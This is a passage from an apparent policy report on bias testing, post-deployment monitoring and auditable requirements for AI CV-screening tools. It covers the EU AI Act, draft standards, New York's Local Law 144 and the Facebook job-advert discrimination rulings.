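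A pass at this level is stronger evidence than a pass at the other two, because the test covers the prompt, the documents, the software around the model and, if recruiters took part, their reactions. It also takes the most resources, since the provider needs group labels for real applicants and enough people in each group. The result applies only to applicants like those in the test. The test does not show why a gap exists, so a provider that finds one still needs paired inputs to look for the cause.

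Even a test of the whole product measures bias in that product alone. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across the job market. If five employers used unrelated tools that each rejected 55% of men and 65% of women, about 5% of men and 12% of women who applied to all five would receive five rejections. If all five used the same model and it always made the same decision about a given applicant, those figures would be 55% and 65%. No single provider can detect this pattern from its own data, so a regulator would have to look for it.

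### Results that change with the prompt and the version

A language model can pass a bias test with one wording and fail it with another, and small technical changes can also affect the result. Rozado found that models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, so a test that always put the man first would mostly measure the effect of the order. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* averages scores over several runs because they vary with the random numbers the model uses. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* examines the effects of compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, which can change its answers even though the product's name stays the same.

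The bias profile should identify the exact model version, the full instructions, the settings that control randomness and the order in which the tool reads applications. If the product uses fixed instructions, the provider should test those. If employers can write their own, the provider should choose a range of likely wordings before testing and report the result for each. Suppose the gap is one point with some wordings and eight with others. The average might be four, within a five-point tolerance, but an employer using the worst wording would have an eight-point gap. Applying the tolerance to every wording rather than to the average is stricter, and gives the provider a reason to limit what employers can change.

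### Who holds the evidence

Often one company develops the language model and another builds the hiring product. Neither could complete a bias profile alone, because the developer knows the training data, the fine-tuning and the changes between versions, while the builder knows the instructions given to the model, the kind of applicants and, if its customers cooperate, who got the job.

Under the AI Act, the builder of a high-risk system is normally its provider and has to meet the Act's requirements. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener can become the provider too. Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, which gives it a legal basis for requesting them. But while developers of general-purpose models must prepare information for builders on the origin and curation of training data,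 they have to document their methods for detecting bias only for the authorities.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm.

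Model developers cannot test every use, since a model that drafts marketing copy, screens CVs and summarises medical notes would need a separate set of groups and tolerances for each. This is a good reason to leave testing of a CV tool to its builder, but it does not justify withholding evidence about the model. A standard could require builders to test the finished product, and to use only models whose developers disclose their bias tests with raw counts, announce changes in advance and keep old versions available long enough for builders to test the new one. Small builders have little power to negotiate such terms, so a common requirement would help them most.

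## Monitoring for bias after deployment

A bias test before release covers one version of a system and one set of people. Once employers start using the CV tool, the applicants, the labour market and the recruiters' habits can change. The tool's decisions can also alter the data used to train its next version.

### How a system that passed becomes biased

Suppose the provider corrects the CV tool so that it passes 50% of applicants without a career break and 40% of those with one. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, as before, then 47% of women and 49% of men pass, a gap within a five-point tolerance. An employer then uses the tool for a programme aimed at people returning from parental leave, and 70% of the women who apply have had a break. The women's pass rate falls to 43% and the gap grows to six points, although nobody has changed the tool.

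The relationship between applicants' traits and job outcomes can also change, even if the applicant pool does not. A tool trained before remote work became common may have learned that people with long commutes soon leave. If the job becomes remote, that pattern disappears, but the tool still marks down applicants from outlying districts, where members of an ethnic minority may be more likely to live.

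Users can create a gap between groups that is not in the tool's outputs. If recruiters review rejected applicants and advance 10% of the men but 2% of the women, about 54% of men and 48% of women reach an interview, even though the tool would still pass a test of its outputs.

Feedback is harder to notice because the new data seem to confirm the old decisions. Suppose a benefits office divides 1,000 inspections between two districts in proportion to the fraud it found in each the year before. Fraud is equally common in both, at 5%, but the office starts with 600 inspections in one and 400 in the other. It finds about 30 cases in the first and 20 in the second, so it splits the next year's inspections 60:40 again. More years of data would not correct the imbalance. If the office sent every inspector to the district with more cases, it would stop finding fraud in the other.

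### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources throughout the system's lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The article does not specify a bias measure or how often to check. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the compulsory template for these plans, and it has been preparing guidelines on monitoring.

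The duty may already apply to some systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists monitoring and incident reporting as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, two years before the main requirements for those products take effect.

Article 15 covers feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. A CV tool that the provider retrains once a year arguably falls outside this rule, since it does not learn between versions. Article 10 fills much of the gap by requiring the provider to examine each new set of training data for the same problem.

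Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to monitoring. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging for AI systems, covers the content and structure of these records. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (for providers, see Article 19 in the amended text from Osborne Clarke). That minimum is too short for the CV tool if managers first rate new staff after a year, because the provider could delete the record of a decision before learning whether it was right.

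Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system according to them and keep the provider informed where relevant. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. Because the employer's monitoring depends on the instructions, a provider that wants pass rates by group should ask for them in the instructions.

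### When bias becomes a reportable incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", wording that the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. The Commission asked for comments on the draft in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

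The provider normally has to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states, as a hiring tool sold across Europe could.

These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a gap that grows over months. A growing gap does not become an infringement on a particular day, and an employer may be able to justify it. A provider could therefore claim that it was not "aware" of an infringement until a court ruled. A standard could prevent this by requiring the provider, within a fixed time after every confirmed alarm, to decide whether to report and to record the date of that decision.

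### What the standards add

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, has separate clauses on collecting information after release, reviewing it and deciding what to do, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, requires a compliance strategy that covers monitoring and serious incidents. It defines monitoring as "repeatedly determining the status" of a system, so a single check after launch would not be enough.

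ISO/IEC TS 12791 recommends monitoring whether steps taken against bias keep working, and leaves the organisation to decide how large a change should cause concern. Under prEN 18283, the provider could reuse the measures and tolerances from its bias profile in its monitoring plan. But Napolitano reports that the draft recommends testing real-world outcomes without requiring it, so the plan could leave out outcomes such as who gets an interview.

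### What to record and compare

For each application, the log should contain the date, the vacancy, the tool's version and settings, its score and decision, any change the recruiter made, and the last stage the applicant reached. The employer can keep the group labels itself and send the provider only monthly counts for each group, such as 200 applicants, 60 passed and 24 interviewed.

The provider should track the bias measure from the bias profile so that it can compare results before and after release. It should also track the gap in interviews, which would reveal uneven decisions by recruiters. It should compare similar vacancies, because if more women start applying for jobs with few places, their overall pass rate will fall even if the tool treats them as before.

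Where employers supply no group labels, the provider can still check whether the applicants have changed. Lenders often use the population stability index for this:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over the categories of a feature. In the example of returning parents, if equal numbers of women and men apply, the share of applicants with a career break rises from 20% to 40%, and the index is about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 indicates a major change. Calculating the index requires no sensitive data, but the result does not show whether a change is harmful, and it would not reveal the recruiters' unequal second looks.

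### Setting an alarm

Suppose the tool normally passes 30% of applicants from a small group, makes 200 decisions a month about that group, and then starts to pass only 25%. The 95% margin of error for one month is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 6.4 points

A five-point fall is within that margin, so a monthly test would probably miss it. Over six months the provider has 1,200 decisions and the margin shrinks to 2.6 points, small enough to detect the fall. But if the fall began halfway through the six months, it would average only 2.5 points over the period, which is within the margin, and the provider might not find it until the next six-monthly check. Under a yearly audit, such as New York City requires, the delay could be longer.

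Testing every month also raises the risk of false alarms. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of producing at least one. Staff who investigate several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control, addresses both problems by adding up small shortfalls. Each month the provider calculates

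new total = old total + (30 − this month's pass rate) − 2.5

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The 2.5 points are an allowance for chance, usually set at half the fall that the provider wants to detect. In this example the provider investigates when the total reaches 8. The table shows invented results in which the true pass rate falls to 25% from the fourth month.

| Month | Pass rate | Shortfall from 30% | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
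|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | −1.0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30.5% | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 26.0% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 24.5% | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 25.5% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 25.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 9.0: alarm |

No single month falls outside the 6.4-point margin, but the chart raises an alarm after four months of lower pass rates. By a standard approximation, that is about the average delay for a fall of this size, and false alarms would occur less than once every 15 years. A provider that tracked ten such groups would have a false alarm less than once every 18 months, which is manageable.

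The provider can lower the alarm level to find problems sooner, but this produces more false alarms. It can also reduce the allowance to make the chart more sensitive to slight changes. With the settings above, a lasting two-point fall would take about a year and a half to raise an alarm. That would be too slow for a tool released with a four-point gap and a five-point tolerance, so the settings should depend on how close the gap already is to the tolerance.

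The chart should track the gap between groups rather than one group's pass rate, because a shortage of vacancies could lower everyone's pass rate. The gap is almost as precise a measure if the comparison group is large. With 2,000 decisions a month in that group and a similar pass rate, the one-month margin grows from 6.4 to 6.7 points. A second chart should track changes in the opposite direction, since the tool could also start to disadvantage the larger group.

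A chart without alarms does not prove that the tool is still acceptable, because it starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. The provider should therefore also repeat the equivalence test periodically. With a five-point tolerance, the test needs about 720 people from the small group. Collecting that many would take less than four months in this example, but three years for a group with 20 decisions a month.

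### After an alarm

Someone who did not build the tool should lead the investigation, because its developers have an interest in finding a harmless explanation. After ruling out errors in the counts, the investigator can use a few comparisons to distinguish between the likely causes.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool changed | Results of the current and released versions on the same stored CVs | Restore the earlier version |
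| The applicants changed | Their features now and in the original test | Retest on the new applicants; limit the tool's use or retrain it |
| The world changed | How well the tool's scores predict performance now and before | Retrain on recent data |
| Recruiters treat groups differently | The tool's decisions and the recruiters' final ones, by group | Change the employer's procedure |
| Earlier decisions shaped the data | Versions trained with and without records the tool influenced | Collect data that the tool did not influence |

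While the investigation continues, the employer can have people review every rejection in the affected group and a similar sample from other groups. If the provider has reason to think the tool no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool immediately and inform the employers who use it. If the tool endangers fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authority. An authority that finds a breach can give the provider no more than 15 working days to correct it. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand action when a system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, so the provider could face intervention even if monitoring shows no bias.

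A correction may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe likely corrections, such as retraining on recent data, before release. After any correction, the provider should rerun the output tests and restart the chart.

### When nobody learns whether a rejection was wrong

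Employers usually learn how well applicants perform only if they hire them. So, as in the earlier parole example, the outcomes needed to calculate error rates are missing for everyone the tool rejects.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, the tool passes 350 women and 450 men, and employers find 80% of the passed applicants in each group suitable. The tool seems equally reliable for both groups. The provider then arranges interviews for random samples of 100 rejected women and 100 rejected men, and interviewers find 30 of the women and 10 of the men suitable.

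| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and suitable | 280 | 360 |
| Rejected | 650 | 550 |
| Estimated suitable among the rejected | 195 | 55 |
| Share of suitable applicants who passed | 280 / 475 = 59% | 360 / 415 = 87% |

With samples of 100, the women's true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 67%, and the men's from 80% to 94%. These ranges are narrow enough to show that the tool misses a far larger share of suitable women than of suitable men, which the data on people it passed could not show.

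Random selection gives the best evidence because the rejected people in the sample resemble the rest. An extra interview is cheap, but a lender would lose money on some of the loans it made this way, and a parole board could not release prisoners at random. Other methods avoid that cost but depend on stronger assumptions:

- **Separate assessment.** Rejected applicants can take an anonymous work sample, like the one for checking managers' ratings. This costs less than hiring people, but it may measure only part of the job, and some applicants will decline.
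- **Outcomes elsewhere.** A credit bureau may know whether someone whom one lender rejected repaid another. The second loan may have had different terms, and people whom every lender rejected are missing.
- **Strict and lenient decision-makers.** Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2017. If cases reach judges or recruiters more or less at random, the lenient ones reveal outcomes for people whom the strict ones would have rejected. The method cannot cover people whom even the most lenient reject.
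- **Statistical estimates.** Lenders predict how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted ones with similar records. This fails if the decision also used information that the records lack, such as an impression from an interview.

For hiring, a standard could require interviews with a small random sample of rejected applicants where practicable, and a separate assessment where they are not. A provider that can do neither should rely on selection rates and state that it does not know the tool's error rates.

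### The Facebook job-advert cases

Facebook's delivery of job adverts is the clearest European example of bias that appears only when a system is in use. In the test described in Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the campaigners specified only that the adverts should be shown to adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there. They also had to choose a campaign objective, and they used one that directed adverts to the people Facebook considered most likely to click. Facebook's algorithm then selected which of those adults saw each advert.

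Ekklesia, a British news site, also reports that in the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the people shown an ad for a receptionist job, and men made up 79% of those shown one for a chef. In France, men were 12% of the audience for a psychologist job ad, and women were a quarter of the audience for a pilot job ad.

The campaigners could not see how many women were on Facebook at the time or how other advertisers' bids affected delivery. But the adverts had the same targeting instructions, so their audiences could be compared. A shortage of women online might explain why few women saw the mechanic's advert, but not why women were 93% of those who saw the one for preschool teachers.

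Meta's main defence was that the algorithm only followed users' interests, and the test could not show whether this was true. Even if it was, showing an advert to the people most likely to click can turn a modest difference in interest into a much larger difference in who sees the advert. If 3% of men and 2% of women would click on a mechanic's advert, men would account for 60% of the clicks from an audience with equal numbers of men and women. An algorithm that used only these averages to maximise clicks would show the advert to men alone, and would then collect no new evidence about women's interest.

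*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, a US audit, tried to separate the platform's effect from differences in qualifications. It compared adverts for similar jobs at pairs of companies whose workforces had different shares of women. Facebook's delivery differed by sex in ways that qualifications could not justify, but the audit found no such skew on LinkedIn. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, a separate European test, found that the gap between any two adverts on Google never exceeded 20 percentage points. Google required different bidding settings, so its results are not directly comparable with Facebook's.

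The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish company had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, an account by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, says that the outside research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta had acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor for and neutralise stereotyping by the algorithm. That duty came from equality law, so a company may have to monitor for bias even where the AI Act does not yet apply.

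France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It called this indirect discrimination, although treating people differently because of their sex would normally be direct discrimination. The regulator recommended measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

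Meta had told Global Witness in 2023 that it restricted how advertisers could target job adverts and did not let them target by gender. Those restrictions could not have prevented the result, because Global Witness had not targeted either sex and the gap arose when the algorithm chose the audience.

In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over housing adverts by agreeing to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. The settlement set numerical targets and provided for court oversight, but it covered only housing adverts in the United States.

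Under prEN 18283, the choice of who sees an advert would probably count as an output, so testing it would be mandatory. But a test before release could easily miss bias, because delivery depends on live clicks and competing bids. The provider would have to keep measuring actual audiences. Outsiders could also measure them on Facebook, because anyone can buy an advert and see a breakdown of its audience, but they have no comparable way to test a CV tool inside an employer's recruitment system.

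## Writing requirements an auditor can check

An inspector who checks a CV tool depends mainly on the provider's records. Those records help only if the standard's requirements are specific enough for the inspector to tell whether the provider has met them.

### What makes a requirement auditable

An auditable requirement states who must act, what observable action or number is required, and what counts as passing. It also calls for evidence that two auditors would interpret the same way.

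CEN and CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a presentation for the staff who support technical committees, gives the example of a slicing machine that "shall not exceed an emission sound pressure level of 70 dB(A)". Two auditors could disagree about whether a machine meets even this clear limit if one measured the noise beside the blade and the other from across the room, so the standard also needs to specify a measurement method.

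The European Commission asked for the same things in its 2025 request. Where applicable, harmonised standards must include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for assessing compliance. Many drafts do not meet these requirements. CEN and CENELEC list the main reasons draft harmonised standards of all kinds failed their assessments between January 2024 and November 2025. Two reasons concerned Annex Z, which links a standard's clauses to the law. The others were tests that were not reproducible or objectively verifiable, and wording that left room for arbitrary choices. Such wording is the likely weak point of prEN 18283.

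The presentation also advises drafters not to use technical reports or technical specifications as compulsory references. prEN 18283 therefore cannot make the formulas in TR 24027 or the procedures in TS 12791 compulsory just by citing them. Its drafters have to write anything compulsory into the standard itself.

### One clause written in two ways

A clause such as "appropriate measures shall be taken against bias" does not identify who must act, what they must do or what evidence they must keep, and "appropriate" leaves readers to choose their own criterion. Article 10 of the AI Act is almost as general, so a standard that only repeated its wording would add nothing.

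For the CV tool, a process requirement could read:

> Before each release, the provider shall compare the pass rates of every pair of groups in the bias profile. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, the provider shall test at least three ways of reducing it and record the accuracy and the gap for each. A named manager outside the development team shall decide whether to release the system and shall sign and date the reasons.

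An auditor would ask for the comparison, the log of the three attempts and the signed decision. Two auditors should agree on whether these exist, although they may disagree about whether the reasons are sound.

An outcome requirement could read:

> The provider shall not release the system unless, for every pair of groups in the bias profile, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates lies entirely between −5 and +5 percentage points. The provider shall test the system on a random sample of applications from the previous 12 months, excluding any used in development, and shall register the sample before testing.

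The auditor can recalculate the interval for each pair of groups from how many people in each group applied and how many passed.

| | Process requirement | Outcome requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches | A provider that never tested, or that found a gap and did nothing | A tool with a ten-point gap, however hard the provider tried to reduce it |
| What it misses | A provider that follows every step and still releases a tool with a ten-point gap | Harm that barely affects the number, such as rejecting every pregnant applicant |
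| How a provider could game it | Test three weak remedies that it expects to fail | Leave out awkward groups, or pass extra people whom recruiters will reject later |

The last kind of gaming is easy. If the tool passes 350 of 1,000 women and 450 of 1,000 men, the provider could pass another 100 women at random. The rates would then be equal, but if recruiters rejected those 100 women at the next stage, no more women would get jobs. Choosing people by sex could also be direct discrimination against men. To prevent this gaming, the standard would have to apply the limit to interviews or job offers too, and the provider would need the employer's data to show compliance.

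The process requirement works better for groups with too few people to test, because it can make the provider look for more data while the tool is in use. An outcome requirement alone would keep the tool off the market until the provider had enough data to test. That may be right for a tool that makes final decisions, but it is harsh for one that only suggests candidates to a recruiter who reads every CV.

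A standard can set a numerical limit where the sample is large enough and require fixed steps where it is not. The European Commission seems to allow this, since it describes harmonised standards as performance-based but also accepts process-based specifications.

### The rules of New York's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to make bias auditable with numbers through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

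The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the auditor's calculations. If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants in place of the selection rate.

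The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

The audit covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and all 14 combinations of them. It can therefore reveal a disadvantage for Black women that separate comparisons by sex and race would not show. But it does not cover age, disability or religion, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still have excellent ratios.

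An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This prevents a handful of people from producing an alarming ratio by chance, but a minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a precise result. In one of the department's examples, which has only 168 applicants, groups of four exceed 2%, so the auditor can't exclude them. The summary must still give the size and the selection or scoring rate of any excluded group, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

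Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, provided that each one either contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the tool passes 20% of 1,000 women and 40% of 1,000 men at one employer, which gives an impact ratio of 0.50. At the other employers, it passes half of 4,000 women and half of 4,000 men. The pooled rates are 44% and 48%, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.92.

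The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows the pooled data to come from dissimilar jobs. It also bars auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex. This avoids the errors of methods based on names and addresses, but applicants who do not give this information are left out of the ratios, and the summary reports only their number.

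Most importantly, Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the department's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

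Local Law 144 is therefore only a partial outcome requirement. It names the employer as the responsible party and defines a number, but it sets no criterion for that number to meet. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What 391 employers published

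For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They behaved like job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and gave employers a chance to correct it. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses.

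| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors left out a further 20% of ratios because the groups were too small, and many of these concerned Indigenous people.

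The published results may be unrepresentative, because employers with poor results had good reason not to publish them. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

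The penalties are low enough to make withholding a ratio attractive. At $1,500 a day, the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published ratio could cost much more.

### Why silence is impossible to interpret

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same CV tool in scoring formulas that applicants cannot see. The law applies to the first employer's use because it gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each, but not to the second's, which gives the score 30% and an interview 40%.

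*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this as "unfettered discretion" for employers to decide whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers in *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law did not cover them.

The lack of a published audit is not evidence that an employer broke the law, so the researchers call it "null compliance". An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may not know about the law or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may be hiding an audit. It may also have sent its notices by email or put its audit on a page that the students did not find.

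Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many employers the law covers. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 published audits. If only those 14 used covered tools, all covered employers complied with the duty to publish, but if 140 used them, the compliance rate was only 10%.

The researchers suggest basing the law's coverage on what a tool does rather than on how an employer claims to use it, and collecting all audits in one public repository. The city could also require every employer that uses scoring software to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why the law does not apply. Filing neither would then be a violation that an inspector could identify.

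The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem, because a provider can decide that a system used in hiring or credit is not high-risk. But the provider must document that decision before selling the system, and authorities can challenge it. A system in these areas is also always high-risk if it profiles people, as a tool that scores individual applicants does. CV tools are therefore harder to exempt under the Act than under New York's definition.

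### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

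The city relied on complaints to find violations, so the state's auditors tested whether complaints reached the department that enforces the law. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. They also re-examined 32 published bias audits that the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

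The second exercise was close to a direct test of whether two auditors would read the same evidence the same way, and they did not. Vague rules may explain part of the difference, but the department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, so more precise requirements would have helped only if the department had applied them.

DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints and to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help with the coverage problem because an inspector could see how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

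New York never set a numerical limit, so its experience is a stronger argument against relying on disclosure than against limits. A limit would attach consequences to the ratios, but it would also give employers another reason to claim that the law does not apply to them. A city or standards body that wants to set a limit should therefore first define who the law or standard covers.

### Who checks under the AI Act

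Most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare need no external audit before they reach the market, as Napolitano points out. The provider checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Outside bodies have a larger role for some biometric systems and for regulated products such as medical devices.

According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience of product safety but not of the risks these systems pose. New York's experience gives this some support, since a shortage of auditors is one possible reason for employers' silence there.

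Providers also have the data and know how the system works, so they can repeat a test for every new version with little extra work. The Act allows them to use sensitive data to find bias only if other parties can't access it, which could make it hard for an outside auditor to check individual disability records. The auditor might have to rely on anonymous counts.

A provider that assesses its own tool has a conflict of interest, because it loses money if the tool fails. Mittelstadt considers self-assessment a weaker form of oversight than assessment by a third party or a regulator. A provider can choose flattering samples or interpret unclear results in its own favour, and people outside the company might not look at the file until someone complains. Bias is also harder for customers to notice than a fault in a slicing machine, because an employer does not see the suitable people a tool wrongly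 rejected.

Outside auditors can have similar incentives if the companies they examine choose and pay them. New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a material financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, and an employer can replace one whose conclusions it dislikes.

*Null Compliance* cites an experiment on this problem by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in Gujarat, India. Auditors of factory pollution reported more truthfully when the researchers and the regulator assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The factories also reduced their pollution.

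The EU could use the same method without auditing every system. Providers could keep assessing their own systems, while authorities picked a random sample of systems each year and assigned an auditor to each. The Commission already has the power to extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other uses that now rely on self-assessment. In its 2025 request, it told CEN and CENELEC to prepare for both self-assessment and outside assessment.

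For now, most outside checking will happen after a system reaches the market. National market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

Equality bodies have narrower powers. Under Article 77, as Mittelstadt described it in 2024, they can request documents in accessible language and, if these are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test of the system. Only bodies named by their national government have these powers.

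The wording of the standard affects how useful these powers are. Under the outcome requirement above, an authority could ask for the registered sample and repeat the calculation. If the standard required only "appropriate measures", the authority would have to argue with the provider about what was appropriate.

### Why conformity does not settle a discrimination claim

The presumption of conformity applies under the AI Act but not under equality law. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) argues that the Act treats bias as a technical property of a product and leaves discrimination to equality law. A system that meets all the Act's requirements may therefore still discriminate.

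In a discrimination case under EU law, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate or, for indirect discrimination, that it can justify the disadvantage. The AI Act's presumption of conformity does not replace either step.

The first step is difficult for someone rejected by a CV tool, because she knows her own result but not the pass rates for women and men. Article 86 of the Act may entitle her to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, but Deman thinks this explanation is unlikely to include detailed technical documentation. Authorities, not claimants, have the right to obtain that documentation, and a claimant who did get it might be unable to afford an expert to analyse it.

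In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer of Russian origin wanted to know whom a German company had hired instead of her. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that national courts could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything. A court could treat an employer's refusal to reveal the pass rates of its CV tool in the same way.

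The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive with duties to disclose evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The bias profile as evidence

A bias profile could give the claimant much of the information she lacks. The profile for the CV tool shows pass rates of 35% for women and 45% for men, which could help her establish a presumption of discrimination. If the provider also had to log other versions of the tool, she might learn that one had a much smaller gap and was almost as accurate. The employer would then struggle to show that the penalty on career breaks was necessary.

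Getting the profile into court is harder because the provider holds it, while the claim is usually against the employer. An equality body may obtain the profile under Article 77 but must respect the Act's confidentiality rules, so it may be unable to pass it to the claimant. The instructions for use may be a better route. Article 13 requires them to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups, and the employer has a copy that a court could ask to see. A standard could make this route more reliable by requiring the instructions always to include the group sizes, pass rates and tolerances from the bias profile.

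An employer could also present the profile as evidence that it chose a carefully tested tool, and a provider could rely on it if an employer lost a case and tried to recover its costs from the provider. Evidence that the provider looked for alternatives would be relevant to whether the disadvantage was necessary.

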